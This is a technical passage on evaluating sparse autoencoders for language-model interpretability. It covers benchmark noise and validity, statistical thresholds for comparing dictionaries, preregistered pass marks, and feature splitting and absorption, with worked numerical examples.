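Feature absorption is a side effect of sparsity. If an SAE has a latent for pigs, it can lower its L0 by keeping its mammal latent inactive on pigs and adding the mammal information to the pig latent's direction. The reconstruction is just as good, but "mammal" is no longer an accurate label for the mammal latent. SAEBench measures absorption using the first letters of words, for example by checking whether a latent for words that start with S fails to activate on some of them.

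To test unlearning, the researchers pick latents that are often active on biology texts but rarely on general ones, and set them to negative values whenever they activate. The score is the lowest accuracy they can reach on questions about dangerous biology while accuracy on unrelated subjects stays above 99%.

Sparse probing is the probing test that Korznikov and colleagues used on their partly random dictionaries. In this suite it has 35 yes-or-no tasks. Each uses a classifier trained on only the $k$ latents that differ most between the two classes. High accuracy with $k = 1$ means the SAE has nearly isolated the concept in one latent.

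SCR and TPP set latents to zero instead of raising them. Raising one latent can change an output even when many latents share the concept, but zeroing a few removes the concept only if they hold nearly all of it.

For SCR, the researchers train a classifier to tell professors from nurses using biographies in which every professor is male and every nurse is female. The classifier can therefore rely on gender as much as on profession. They set the latents that matter most for predicting gender to zero, and test the classifier on biographies with every combination of gender and profession:

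$$\text{SCR} = \frac{A_{\text{after}} - A_{\text{before}}}{A_{\text{ideal}} - A_{\text{before}}}$$

Here $A_{\text{before}}$ and $A_{\text{after}}$ are the classifier's accuracies before and after the removal, and $A_{\text{ideal}}$ is the accuracy of a classifier trained directly on profession. If these are 65%, 74% and 95%, the score is $9/30 = 0.30$.

TPP extends the idea to several classes. The researchers train one classifier for each of five professions, remove the latents that matter most to one of them, and measure how much accuracy every classifier loses. If $D_{ij}$ is the loss of classifier $j$ when they remove the latents for class $i$, then

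$$\text{TPP} = \operatorname*{mean}_{i}\, D_{ii} - \operatorname*{mean}_{i \neq j}\, D_{ij}.$$

If removing the dentist latents costs the dentist classifier 12 percentage points and the others 2 on average, dentists contribute 0.10 to the score.

SCR and TPP don't run the rest of the language model, so they measure how well an SAE separates concepts but can't show that the model uses the SAE's latents.

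### Better reconstruction and worse separation

An ordinary SAE only has to reconstruct activations with its whole dictionary. A Matryoshka SAE also has to do it with just the first part, because its training loss adds up the errors of several nested dictionaries:

$$\mathcal{L} = \sum_{m} \|x - \hat{x}_m\|_2^2$$

The reconstruction $\hat{x}_m$ uses only the first $m$ latents. In a dictionary of 4,096 latents, for example, $m$ might take the values 128, 512, 2,048 and 4,096. The first latents have to represent common, general concepts without relying on the more specific latents that come later.

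At an L0 between 40 and 200, Matryoshka SAEs had the best scores on five of the eight metrics (absorption, sparse probing, RAVEL, SCR and TPP), although they reconstructed activations less accurately than TopK and BatchTopK SAEs. Similarly, Gated SAEs recovered more of the loss than P-anneal SAEs but had more absorption. Karvonen and colleagues conclude that better reconstruction at a given sparsity doesn't reliably come with better scores on the other metrics.

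Dictionary size also has mixed effects, which loss recovered and autointerp alone would not show. Increasing the dictionary from about 4,000 to 65,000 latents generally improved both metrics for all the designs. However, absorption got worse (only slightly for Matryoshka SAEs), and SCR fell for most of the other designs.

The Matryoshka advantage often disappeared above an L0 of 200, and there was no advantage on SCR for Pythia-160M. Karvonen and colleagues suspect that a model this small represents concepts such as professions too weakly for the test to work.

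### Repeating the tests on one SAE

In May 2026, David Chanin, who had worked on SAEBench, audited the suite in *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?* He examined sparse probing, SCR, TPP, autointerp and RAVEL, along with sae-probes, a later addition to the suite that runs sparse probing on 113 datasets instead of five. He left out unlearning and absorption.

To measure the noise in each test, Chanin took one SAE with about 65,000 latents from Gemma Scope and ran every test on it five times with different random seeds. The SAE never changed, so all the variation came from the tests. In this table, the numbers after SCR and TPP are how many latents the test removes:

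| Test | Average score | Standard deviation | Smallest reliable difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| sae-probes, five latents | 0.800 | 0.002 | 0.008 |
| RAVEL, overall score | 0.706 | 0.001 | 0.004 |
| Sparse probing, five latents | 0.852 | 0.003 | 0.012 |
| Autointerp | 0.839 | 0.004 | 0.016 |
| Sparse probing, one latent | 0.722 | 0.009 | 0.035 |
| SCR, 10 | 0.174 | 0.008 | 0.031 |
| SCR, 500 | 0.351 | 0.022 | 0.086 |
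| TPP, 50 | 0.094 | 0.021 | 0.083 |
| TPP, 500 | 0.345 | 0.010 | 0.039 |

The last column shows how far apart two SAEs have to be, if a researcher tests each one once, for the difference to be significant at the 95% level. When single scores have a standard deviation of $s$, the difference between two of them has a standard deviation of $\sqrt{2}\,s$. Chanin multiplies this by 2.78 instead of the usual 1.96, because he estimated $s$ from only five runs:

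$$\Delta^* = 2.78 \times \sqrt{2}\,s \approx 3.93\,s$$

TPP scores with 50 latents are noisy, with a standard deviation equal to 23% of their average. Another SAE would need almost twice this one's score for a single run of each to separate them. Chanin estimates that the noise differs between SAEs by up to about a factor of two, so these thresholds are only a rule of thumb for other SAEs.

RAVEL's overall score varies much less between runs than the two scores it averages, cause and isolation, which had standard deviations of 0.019 and 0.018. When one of these rises, the other must therefore tend to fall. Anyone who reports them separately should average each over several runs.

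### Scores during training

A test with low noise can still be consistently wrong. To check validity, Chanin trained four quite different SAEs (BatchTopK and Matryoshka, with 50 or 100 active latents) on 1.5 billion tokens each and tested them repeatedly during training. A metric that tracks quality should generally improve as an SAE trains. Autointerp, both kinds of sparse probing and RAVEL's overall score all improved.

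SCR and TPP with 500 latents removed fell during training, as if the SAEs were getting worse. TPP fell for all four SAEs when Chanin removed 50 or more latents, but rose for all four when he removed ten or fewer. SCR fell for both BatchTopK SAEs even when he removed only ten. In an earlier experiment, Karvonen and colleagues had found, oddly, that SAEs trained on a Pythia model with random weights scored higher on TPP than SAEs trained on the real model. They warned against comparing TPP across models, because the classifiers start from a lower accuracy on the random model.

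Long training may make SAEs worse at separating concepts, as larger dictionaries seem to. But a metric that improves or declines depending on how many latents the researcher removes can't show whether it does.

Chanin also checked how well the metrics distinguish SAEs that are nearly the same, which is the comparison researchers often need when they tune a design. He trained four variants of a Matryoshka SAE that differed only in how many nested dictionaries each training step used, with three random seeds per variant. For each metric, he calculated how much of the variation in scores came from the choice of variant:

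$$\text{share} = \frac{V_{\text{variant}}}{V_{\text{variant}} + V_{\text{seed}} + V_{\text{checkpoint}}}$$

$V_{\text{seed}}$ is the variance between training runs of the same variant, and $V_{\text{checkpoint}}$ is the variance between points in one run. A share above 0.20 would arise by chance less than one time in 1,000. Only seven of 34 metrics exceeded it, counting each setting of a test as a separate metric. These were the fraction of live latents, three measures of reconstruction, sae-probes with one and five latents, and RAVEL's overall score. The share was 0.16 for autointerp and 0.05 for sparse probing with one latent, where the training seed accounted for 0.71.

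Some of the other 27 metrics may have failed to separate the variants because the variants were about equally good in those respects. The variants did differ in reconstruction, since the reconstruction measures ranked them in the same order for every seed. But SAEBench found these measures to be a poor guide to everything else.

### Known features

Chanin used *SynthSAEBench*, which he built with Adrià Garriga-Alonso, to check whether the metrics track an SAE's true quality. It generates artificial activations with 768 entries from 16,384 known features. About two thirds of the features form trees, in which a feature such as "dog" can be present only if "animal" is, and never together with "bird". Others tend to occur together. The SAEs have only 4,096 latents, because dictionaries for real models are probably also too small to represent every feature.

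Two scores measure how well an SAE recovers the features. The mean correlation coefficient (MCC) pairs each latent with a different feature so that the directions match as closely as possible, and averages the cosine similarities:

$$\text{MCC} = \frac{1}{4096}\sum_{j=1}^{4096} |d_j \cdot f_{\pi(j)}|$$

Here $d_j$ is a latent's direction and $f_{\pi(j)}$ is its paired feature's direction. The F1 score measures whether latents are active at the right times. It is the harmonic mean of precision $P$ and recall $R$, $2PR/(P+R)$, averaged over the latents.

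Of the five designs that Chanin and Garriga-Alonso compared, Matryoshka SAEs had the best MCC and F1 scores, despite explaining relatively little variance. Matching Pursuit SAEs, which choose latents one at a time to fit whatever error remains, explained the most variance but had poor MCC and F1 scores. When the researchers packed the features into fewer dimensions, these SAEs explained even more variance while recovering the features less well, so they were fitting the accidental overlaps between features. Even the best F1 score was only about 0.88, compared with 0.974 for ordinary classifiers trained on the known features.

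For the audit, Chanin trained 35 SAEs on this data and calculated the rank correlation between each test's scores and the SAEs' true quality:

| Test | Latents used or removed | Correlation with MCC | Correlation with F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sparse probing | 1 | +0.70 | +0.31 |
| Sparse probing | 16 | +0.49 | −0.22 |
| SCR | 10 | +0.65 | +0.41 |
| SCR | 500 | −0.64 | −0.42 |
| TPP | 10 | −0.03 | −0.69 |
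| TPP | 500 | +0.60 | −0.49 |

Sparse probing tracks MCC reasonably well, but it stops distinguishing good SAEs from mediocre ones. With 16 latents, nearly every SAE had an accuracy above 99%, while their MCC ranged from 0.56 to 0.79. SCR with 500 latents tends to rank better SAEs lower. SCR with ten latents correlates with MCC about as well as sparse probing does, so the case against it is weaker. But it gave a perfect dictionary, made from the true features, a lower score than 11 of the 35 trained SAEs. On three altered versions of the data, its correlation with MCC ranged from −0.10 to +0.90, though these figures are very imprecise because each version had only five trained SAEs.

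Chanin could not test autointerp or RAVEL this way because they require real text or a real language model. Steady scores on these two benchmarks are therefore not evidence that the benchmarks measure the right thing.

The Matryoshka result seems fairly reliable even without SCR and TPP, because these SAEs also did best on absorption, RAVEL, sparse probing and the known features. However, the synthetic data may overstate their advantage, because so many of its features form trees, a structure that nested dictionaries suit best.

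### Deciding between 0.839 and 0.850

Suppose SAE A scores 0.839 on autointerp and SAE B scores 0.850, each in a single run. The difference of 0.011 is below the threshold of 0.016, so the researcher can't say that B is better. If the two were equally good, a gap at least this large would appear about 12% of the time. She also hasn't shown that they are equal, because the 95% range for the true difference is $0.011 \pm 0.016$, which means B could be anywhere from 0.005 worse to 0.027 better.

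Repeating the test on both SAEs makes the averages more precise. With $S$ runs of each, the threshold is

$$\Delta^*_S = t_{2S-2}\; s\,\sqrt{2/S},$$

where $t_{2S-2}$ is a multiplier from the t-distribution that gets smaller as more runs make the estimate of the noise more reliable. With a standard deviation of 0.004, the thresholds are:

| Runs of each SAE | Threshold in standard deviations | Threshold for autointerp |
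|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3.93 | 0.016 |
| 3 | 2.27 | 0.009 |
| 5 | 1.46 | 0.006 |

(Chanin gives about 1.6 and 1.0 standard deviations for three and five runs, but his formula yields the larger numbers here.) If the averages are still 0.011 apart after three runs each, the researcher can rank B above A. But the gap may well shrink, and if it falls to 0.005, even five runs each won't be enough to rank them.

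These runs can only show that one trained SAE scores higher than another. To claim that B's *design* is better, she has to train each design several times, because a lucky random start could explain the result. Suppose three SAEs of design A score 0.838, 0.846 and 0.841, and three of design B score 0.850, 0.843 and 0.848. The averages are 0.842 and 0.847. The standard deviation within each design is about 0.0038, so the threshold is $2.27 \times 0.0038 = 0.009$. The difference of 0.005 is below the threshold, so the designs are tied.

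### Metrics, seeds and ties

Chanin recommends reporting reconstruction, sae-probes, sparse probing, autointerp and RAVEL's overall score, and avoiding SCR and TPP. Avoiding those two seems sensible for ranking, since the order of methods can depend on how many latents they remove.

A comparison should include reconstruction or RAVEL, because probing and autointerp don't use the decoder. When Chanin shuffled an SAE's decoder directions, so that each latent kept its activity but got another latent's direction, the sae-probes score stayed at 0.881 and the autointerp score at 0.790, while RAVEL's overall score fell from 0.697 to 0.290.

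Karvonen and colleagues advise training each design at several sparsity levels, with L0 between 20 and 200, because many of the metrics depend strongly on L0.

For designs with similar scores, three training seeds each is a reasonable minimum, and five would detect differences of about one and a half standard deviations. Training is the main expense. On one high-end graphics processor, each of Chanin's SAEs took about 3 hours to train on 300 million tokens and 12 hours on 1.5 billion. Repeating autointerp is cheap by comparison, as his whole study of noise cost about $30 in language model fees. If two designs differ by many times the threshold, one seed may be enough.

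Testing many designs also produces false winners. Seven designs make 21 pairs, so even if all seven were equally good, we would expect about one pair to differ significantly at the 95% level. Anyone who picks the best of many designs should confirm the result with new seeds.

Two designs should be reported as tied if the difference between their scores is below the threshold, or if their order changes between training seeds, neighbouring values of L0 or similar settings of the same test. The report should give the averages, the number of runs and the range for the true difference, so that readers can see how large an advantage one design could still have. If one design is reliably better on sae-probes and the other on RAVEL, the report should give both scores and call the result a trade-off rather than a tie.

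## Setting thresholds and combining the measures

A ranking shows which of two SAEs scores higher, but both could still be too poor to count as a success. To judge whether an SAE succeeds, a researcher needs a threshold for each measure and a rule for combining the results. If she chooses these after seeing the scores, she can nearly always find criteria that her SAE meets.

### Pass marks and descriptions

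A pass mark is a value that a researcher commits to in advance, so that missing it counts as a failure. Most of the figures in SAE papers do a different job. They describe what a dictionary achieved, define a term, or select latents for further tests:

| Measure | Figure | Who used it | What it was |
|---|---|---|---|
| Variance explained | At least 65% | Templeton and colleagues | Description of the result |
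| Variance explained | 85% | Korznikov and colleagues | Description of the result |
| L0 | Under 300 | Templeton and colleagues | Description of the result |
| L0 | 80–320 | Korznikov and colleagues | Range of settings tested |
| L0 | 20–200 | Karvonen and colleagues | Recommended range for comparisons |
| Dead latents | Never active in 10 million tokens | Templeton and colleagues | Definition |
| Dead latents | Active less than once per million tokens | Korznikov and colleagues | Definition, used to exclude latents |
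| Autointerp | At least 0.8 | Bills and colleagues | Cutoff for counting neurons |
| Autointerp | Above 0.7 | Korznikov and colleagues | Meaning of "highly interpretable" |
| Autointerp | At least 0.9 | Tian and colleagues | Filter before a test of recall |
| Human rating | Over 8 points out of 14 | Bricken and colleagues | Meaning of "quite interpretable" |
| Steering | Average of 0.165 out of 2 | Wu and colleagues | Description of the result |
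| Steering | Output score of at least 0.1 | Arad and colleagues | Filter before a steering test |

None of these figures appears to be a pass mark for the study that used it. Some are cutoffs, but they apply to single latents or neurons. For example, the cutoff of 0.8 determines which neurons count as well explained, but not how many the study had to find to succeed. Whether finding 1,000 of them was a success depends on what the researchers had hoped for.

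Reported results can also become standards through repetition. The SAEs trained on Claude 3 Sonnet explained 65% of the variance. A researcher might cite that figure to defend an SAE that explains 70%, even though 65% isn't known to be sufficient.

Cutoffs for single latents are often arbitrary too. Liu and Deng (2026), in *What Does a Sparse Autoencoder Feature Do?*, looked for latents tied to a coherent group of tokens, such as "trust", "trusted" and "mistrust". They took the ten tokens each latent promotes most and measured how similar these were in spelling and in the model's representation. They also measured how concentrated the latent's effect was on a few tokens. All three measures varied continuously, with no obvious cutoff. After inspecting examples, they set each cutoff at that measure's median for a layer two thirds of the way through the model. On average across layers, 24% of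 latents in Gemma 2 2B and 26% in Gemma 2 9B passed all three cutoffs.

By definition, half of the latents in the chosen layer pass each measure, so at most 50% could pass all of them. Requiring the top quarter instead would have lowered that limit to 25%. The percentages therefore depend on an arbitrary cutoff and are weak evidence of how many latents have a clear meaning. The comparison between layers is more reliable, because the layers stayed in nearly the same order (rank correlation of at least 0.95) when Liu and Deng moved the cutoffs anywhere between the 25th and 75th percentiles.

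### Pass marks set in advance

Nobody seems to have counted how many interpretability studies set pass marks in advance. The table suggests that few do, since it includes several of the best-known SAE studies, but these are not a random sample. The clear examples below are all from 2026.

*Sparse Autoencoder Attribution Graphs Are Decided at the Margin* (2026) lists each criterion beside its threshold and result, including the criteria that failed. One failed criterion was that a more flexible way of matching features would improve on one-to-one matching by less than 0.19, a quarter of what one-to-one matching left over. The actual gain was 0.35. Another criterion, a difference under 0.2, passed with a result of 0.16. Defining a threshold as a quarter of another quantity at least gives readers a reason for it, which the number alone would not.

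In a study of feature absorption, *HiPACE* (2026) defined three outcomes for a predicted correlation. A value of −0.6 or lower would be a pass, a value above −0.3 would falsify the prediction, and anything between would be a partial success. The correlation was +0.41. The researchers then suggested that their measure might be at fault, because a latent can more easily score well by chance on a small group of words than on a large one. They may be right, but they still counted the prediction as falsified and left open only whether a corrected measure would give a different result.

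A threshold fixed in advance gives less protection if the researcher can change the measurement. *Polymorphism Is Rotation* (McCann, 2026) set four pass marks for an explanation of a tiny transformer that tracks nested brackets. The explanation failed the first because the mismatch between the model's predictions and the correct algorithm was 1.74 times the limit. It passed the second automatically, because that test compared the explanation's weights with the model's, and McCann had built the explanation from the model's weights.

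The other two thresholds required correlations above 0.99 between the predicted and measured effects of interventions. For one of them, McCann's original prediction method gave correlations between −0.63 and 0.59 across five training runs. McCann replaced it with a method that has to agree with the measurement, apart from rounding error. The explanation then passed both, but McCann says these passes only check the arithmetic. On models trained from other random starts, where the explanation could fail, the correlations were only 0.52–0.69. A researcher should therefore fix the measurement method along with the threshold, and ask whether a bad explanation could pass.

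The rule should also cover uncertain results. *Do Active SAE Feature Planes Carry More Holonomy?* (2026), a study of the geometry of latents in Gemma, based each verdict on where the confidence interval fell relative to a fixed threshold. Its design changed once, to correct an error, before anyone had seen the experiment's data, and the public record includes the change. *Natural Ungrokking* (2026), a study of which rules language models retain during training, scored each prediction as passed, failed or unscoreable. A prediction was unscoreable if a check showed that the instrument or the intervention had not worked, and it could not later be rescored as a pass or a failure. In a steering test, this category could cover prompts on which the model is incoherent even without steering.

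### Prizes and prediction markets

Public criteria have to work for people who disagree, so gaps in their wording matter more. Martian, an interpretability company, has offered $1 million for interpretability research, with a focus on models that write code. It wants methods that generalise, are useful, give complete explanations and scale to the largest models. Awards depend on "how much progress each paper could make on these problems".

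The word "could" makes the criterion a judgement about a paper's potential, and there is no rule for comparing a useful method that works on one model with a general method that nobody can yet use. Martian also says generalisation can mean several things, such as finding the same circuit in a larger model or similar structures in vision and language models. Its summary calls the first problem a lack of mechanistic explanation, but the full text calls it a lack of generality. A well-tested causal explanation of one circuit in one model would satisfy only the first wording.

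Usefulness has the firmest test. Martian wants benchmarks that compare interpretability tools with simple alternatives such as probes and prompting, and it counts the work as successful only if the interpretability tools perform best. Someone still has to choose the tasks. Vague criteria are less of a problem for a prize than for a scientific claim, because the judges only have to choose the best entries, not decide whether anyone has solved interpretability.

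A prediction market needs a definite answer. Manifold, a website where people bet play money, hosts a market called *What percentage of mechanistic interpretability is solved for GPT-2?* Despite the title, its rules don't allow partial answers, so the 33% shown on a copy of the page is the market's estimate of the chance that researchers will eventually agree they have solved GPT-2. One passage in the rules requires them to understand the majority of the model's computations sufficiently, while another requires them to understand its operations fully. As one commenter pointed out, the market stays open indefinitely unless the answer is yes, so nobody can win a bet that GPT-2 will never be solved.

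The creator of a prediction market on understanding a whole model by 2028 had not considered whether a solution would count if an AI found it after taking over. When someone asked, the creator decided that work by AI assistants would count but a solution found after a takeover would not.

Precise rules can still measure the wrong thing. Manifold's *By 2025, percent of 200 Concrete Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability solved?* (2023) resolved at 14%. Its rules counted a problem as solved if a public list showed any existing work on it, so the figure is the share of problems that people had worked on, not the share they had solved.

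MIT CSAIL's *Challenges and Prizes* describes a contest with a precise and relevant criterion. Entrants had to beat the record for rediscovering trojans, which are hidden triggers planted in a network. The organisers knew the right answers. One of the four successful entries had set a new record by the time the contest closed in March 2024. Such a precise criterion supports only a narrow claim, since a method that finds planted triggers in image networks may not explain much else about those networks.

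### Four ways to combine measures

Suppose dictionary A is the one from the worked count, in which 75% of the live latents are legible. It also explains 80% of the variance, and when a researcher tested 50 of its legible latents, 20 steered as their labels predicted. Dictionary B does better on the first two measures and much worse on steering:

| | A | B |
|---|---|---|
| Variance explained | 80% | 95% |
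| Live latents that are legible | 75% | 95% |
| Legible latents that steer as predicted | 40% | 5% |
| Lowest score | 0.40 | 0.05 |
| Ordinary mean | 0.65 | 0.65 |
| Harmonic mean | 0.59 | 0.14 |
| Live latents that are legible and steer as predicted | 30% | 5% |

The simplest rule is to set a minimum for each measure. With a minimum of 30%, A passes and B fails. This rule favors dictionaries with no serious weakness, but it ignores how far each score is from the minimum. If the minimum were 50%, a dictionary with 51% on every measure would pass, while one with 99%, 99% and 49% would fail. The rule also gives easy and hard tests equal weight, so McCann's explanation could pass three of four tests on little evidence.

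An ordinary mean lets a high score compensate for a low one, which is why A and B tie even though B's labels are almost useless for predicting effects. The choice of weights can also decide which one wins. If variance explained gets 60% of the weight and the other measures get 20% each, B wins by 0.77 to 0.71. If steering gets 60% instead, A wins by 0.55 to 0.41. Replacing one measure with a version that gives higher scores can also change the result. If A recovers 97% of the loss and the researcher uses that figure instead of variance explained, A's ordinary mean rises from 0.65 to 0.71 without any change to the dictionary.

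The harmonic mean, which AxBench used, is closer to the lowest score than the plain average is. On RAVEL, it would give an edit that changes nothing 0% instead of 50%. But it still doesn't show which measure was low. It also treats percentages from different measures as comparable, though there is no reason to think that scoring 40% on a steering test is half as good as explaining 80% of the variance.

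A researcher can also report a frontier instead of a single score. A dictionary is on the frontier unless another is at least as good on every measure and better on at least one. A and B are both on it. This approach avoids arbitrary weights and rewards unusual strengths, but it may exclude few dictionaries. If seven designs had unrelated scores on two measures, an average of 2.6 would be on the frontier. With eight measures, as in SAEBench, the average would be about 6.9. Real measures are related, so the frontier would usually be smaller.

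None of these rules requires the same latents to be both legible and causal. A dictionary could score well on both tests if some latents had clear descriptions and others had large effects, even if no latent had both.

In *Finding and using interpretable latents in a neutrino foundation model*, Bonnet-Guerrini, Ioannou-Nikolaides and colleagues (2026) trained an SAE with 1,024 latents on a model that estimates the direction of particles from the light recorded by IceCube, a detector in the Antarctic ice. They fixed every threshold before the evaluation. A latent first had to predict a physical property on new data, and then had to keep predicting it among events with similar brightness, direction and number of light pulses. Only latents that passed both tests went on to a causal test.

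The SAE explained 99.4% of the variance, but only a few latents passed the first two tests. The clearest latent responded to bright events with little noise. Removing it increased the error in the predicted direction by 0.034 degrees, compared with 0.024 degrees for unrelated latents that were active about as often. Removing another latent increased the error by 11–15 degrees, but it had failed the second test because its activity rose with brightness without reliably separating bright events from dim ones.

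The SAE therefore had excellent coverage, some legible latents and a latent with a large effect, but no legible latent that mattered for the predicted direction. The verdict also depends on which output is tested. When the researchers trained a new component to predict the size of the direction error, that component did depend on the bright, low-noise latent.

Requiring the same latents to pass every test also reduces false positives. If all 52,429 live latents in dictionary A were meaningless and each had a 5% chance of passing any one test, about 2,600 would pass a single test. Only about 130 would pass two tests if the tests' errors were independent. *Which Sparse Autoencoder Features Are Real?* (2025) warns that neither automatic scoring nor causal tests normally control the false discovery rate, the expected share of reported findings that are false.

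However, the rule excludes latents that matter only in groups. It also can't include variance explained, which is a property of the whole dictionary, so researchers have to report that separately.

### The joint count for dictionary A

A paper about dictionary A might announce 39,300 validated features, 80% of variance explained and successful steering. Each part has some basis, but the 39,300 latents have passed only the legibility test. The number that are legible and steer as predicted is

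$$52{,}429 \times 0.75 \times 0.40 \approx 15{,}700.$$

This is 30% of the live latents, or 24% of the dictionary's 65,536.

The multiplication is valid because the researcher measured the 40% on a random sample of *legible* latents. If she had tested a random sample of all live latents and 40% had steered, she couldn't multiply the two percentages without assuming that legibility and steering were unrelated. The share of live latents that do both could be anywhere from 15% (about 7,900), if every illegible latent steers, to 40% (about 21,000), if every latent that steers is legible.

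She can't use the 40% from another SAE either. *From Geometric Recovery to Causal Validation* (2026) reports that up to 77% of the features a poor SAE recovered, judged by correlation, were causally inert, compared with 9% for an excellent SAE. Some of the inert features matched the true feature's direction almost perfectly, so requiring a closer match would not have revealed the problem.

The joint count is less precise than the legible count because she ran the steering test on only 50 latents. Allowing for sampling error in both percentages, its 95% range is about 10,200 to 21,200. If she had run the steering test on all 150 latents that passed the legibility test, and 60 had passed both, the range would have been about 12,400 to 19,100.

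Some of the 20 successes may also be accidental. Suppose she swaps labels among the legible latents, and 10% still seem to steer as predicted. If every latent with a correct causal label passes, and 10% of the rest pass by accident, then the share $q$ of legible latents with correct causal labels satisfies $q + 0.10(1 - q) = 0.40$. That makes $q$ about 33%, and the joint count falls to 13,100.

### How much the legible latents cover

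The 80% of variance explained is for the whole dictionary, including the latents nobody can describe. If legible latents account for half of that, they explain about 40% of the total variance. This figure is approximate because the contributions of different latents overlap.

Suppose the activations have a total variance of 100. Call the legible latents' contribution to the reconstruction $a$, the other live latents' contribution $b$ and the error $e$. If the error is unrelated to either contribution, the total is

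$$\mathrm{Var}(a) + \mathrm{Var}(b) + 2\,\mathrm{Cov}(a,b) + \mathrm{Var}(e) = 30 + 30 + 20 + 20 = 100.$$

The covariance term is positive here because the two groups tend to push activations the same way on the same tokens. When the researcher keeps only the legible latents and holds the others at their average contribution, the error is $30 + 20 = 50$, so the legible latents explain 50% of the variance. When she instead holds the legible latents at their average contribution and keeps the others, variance explained falls from 80% to 50%, a loss of 30 percentage points. The 40% figure comes from dividing the overlap equally between the groups. Reporting the 50% and the 30 points would be clearer, since both come from experiments that someone else could repeat.

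Estimating either figure from a sample is risky, because a few very active latents may account for much of the variance and a random sample of 200 could easily miss them. It would be better to score every live latent for legibility first.

The variance covered by the 15,700 latents that pass both tests is even less certain. If they account for 40% of the variance that the legible latents cover, they cover about 16% of the total. But if they rarely activate, they could cover almost none of it.

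### A template

Standard preregistration forms, described in *Preregistering NLP Research* (2021), require researchers to state their hypotheses and their plan of analysis before they begin. A claim about a dictionary needs a few more decisions. This version uses dictionary A as an example:

| Item | What to decide in advance | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Claim | What the result will show, and for which model, layer and kind of text | At least 25% of the live latents in this dictionary are legible and steer as their labels predict |
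| Sample | Which latents to test, and which data to use at each stage | 400 random live latents, with separate texts for writing and scoring descriptions, and separate prompts for choosing the steering strength and testing it |
| Measures | The exact tests, including the judge and the prompts | Detection against similar passages, steering rated for the concept and for fluency, and variance explained with and without the legible latents |
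| Controls | What the scores would be if there were nothing to find | Descriptions and labels swapped between latents, a dictionary with a frozen random encoder, and random steering directions of the same length |
| Cutoffs | When a single latent passes, and why the line is there | A detection score above 95% of those for swapped descriptions, and a fluent answer containing the concept on at least half of the test prompts |
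| Combination rule | How the results become one verdict | The same latent has to pass both tests, and coverage gets its own line in the report |
| Failure | Which results would count against the claim, and which would settle nothing | Pass if the whole 95% range for the joint share is above 25%, fail if it is all below, and otherwise inconclusive |

The plan should also say what would make a test impossible to score, and the report should list any changes to the plan with their dates and reasons. A researcher still exploring a dictionary may not be able to fill in every row. *Preregistering NLP Research* describes a looser kind of preregistration for qualitative work, in which researchers keep updating the document during the study. That suits a first reading of the latents, as long as the researcher tests any resulting claim on latents she has not yet examined.

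The existing data on dictionary A would be inconclusive under the rule in the last row, because the joint share is 30% but its 95% range runs from about 20% to 40%. If 120 of the 400 new latents passed both tests, the share would still be 30%, but the range would run from 25.5% to 34.5%, and the claim would narrowly pass.

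## How scores rise without better explanations

Setting pass marks in advance stops a researcher from changing them to suit the results, but a dictionary can still meet them without explaining the model any better. This is often unintentional. Training an SAE lowers its loss, and some of the easiest ways to lower it make the latents explain the model less well. Tuning a method until its score improves can have the same effect. A researcher can also inflate a score deliberately by choosing measurements she knows are misleading. Readers can rarely tell from a paper which of these happened, but the same checks expose an inflated score in every case.

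### One concept, many latents

The easiest way to raise a count of legible latents is to train a larger dictionary. A concept that had one latent in a small dictionary often has several in a larger one, an effect researchers call feature splitting. Chanin, Wilken-Smith and colleagues (2024), in *A is for Absorption*, studied this effect using latents that respond to the first letter of a word. In a dictionary of about 16,000 latents for Gemma 2 2B, they found one latent for words that start with a lowercase "l" and another for words that start with an uppercase "L".

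They don't regard this as a fault, since both latents are easy to identify and some analyses need the distinction. But it is a mistake to treat the number of latents as the number of concepts. *Learning Multi-Level Features with Matryoshka Sparse Autoencoders* (Bussmann, Nabeshima and colleagues, 2025) cites a finding by Leask and colleagues that when a dictionary doubles in size, only a third of the larger dictionary's latents represent new concepts. Suppose one dictionary has 30,000 legible latents, each for a different concept, and another twice its size has 60,000. If the same fraction holds for legible latents, 20,000 of the 60,000 represent new concepts. The larger dictionary then covers at most 50,000 concepts, 67% more than the smaller one, although it has twice as many legible latents.

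Merging concepts can inflate the count even more. An SAE can represent ten colours and ten shapes with 20 latents, but it could instead learn 100 legible latents, one for each combination, such as "red triangle". The sparsity penalty favours this solution because a red triangle then needs one active latent instead of two.

To detect splitting, a researcher can train a classifier for a concept on the single best latent, then on the best two, and so on. Chanin and colleagues count a split when an extra latent raises the F1 score by more than 0.03, a cutoff they chose after seeing clear splits raise it by 0.05–0.1. *Tree SAE* (2026) uses the same cutoff and counts a latent as representing a first letter if its F1 is above 0.4, a lenient threshold that precision and recall just over 40% would meet. This test needs labelled concepts. Where there are no labels, a researcher can group latents with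 similar descriptions and directions, count the groups, and compare counts only between dictionaries of the same size.

The *share* of latents that are legible can rise even if their number stays the same. Suppose a dictionary of 100,000 latents has 60,000 legible ones, 20,000 illegible ones and 20,000 dead ones, so 75% of the live latents are legible. If a change to the training kills half of the illegible latents, the share rises to 60,000/70,000, or 86%. Leaving out latents that are "too rare to test" has the same effect. A fall in the number of live latents is a sign of this problem, and Huang and colleagues report that number alongside each change they make to an SAE. Dividing by the whole dictionary also solves the problem, because the share is then 60% before and after the change.

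### Feature absorption

In feature absorption, specific latents take over part of a general latent's role. In the best-known example, from Chanin and colleagues, a latent in an early layer of Gemma 2 2B was active on most words that start with S, with an F1 of 0.81, but not on "short". A different latent, which responds to variants of "short", was active instead.

The "short" latent's direction had a cosine of only 0.12 with that of a linear probe for "starts with S", about a fifth of the main latent's cosine. But it was about five times as active, so it added a similar amount of the "starts with S" direction to the activation. Ablating it hurt the model's ability to name the first letter of "short" far more than ablating any other latent did. When the researchers first removed the probe's direction from the latent, ablating it no longer had a significant effect. So the model relied on this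 latent for the information that "short" starts with S, which the latent's label doesn't indicate.

Absorption lowers the training loss. Let $f_1$ be the direction for "starts with S" and $f_2$ the direction for "short", at right angles and with length one. Chanin and colleagues consider SAEs with an amount of absorption $\delta$ between 0 and 1:

$$e_1 = f_1 - \delta f_2, \quad e_2 = f_2, \quad d_1 = f_1, \quad d_2 = f_2 + \delta f_1$$

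The activation for "short" is $f_1 + f_2$, because the word has both properties. The two latents take the values $1 - \delta$ and 1, so the reconstruction is

$$(1-\delta)f_1 + (f_2 + \delta f_1) = f_1 + f_2.$$

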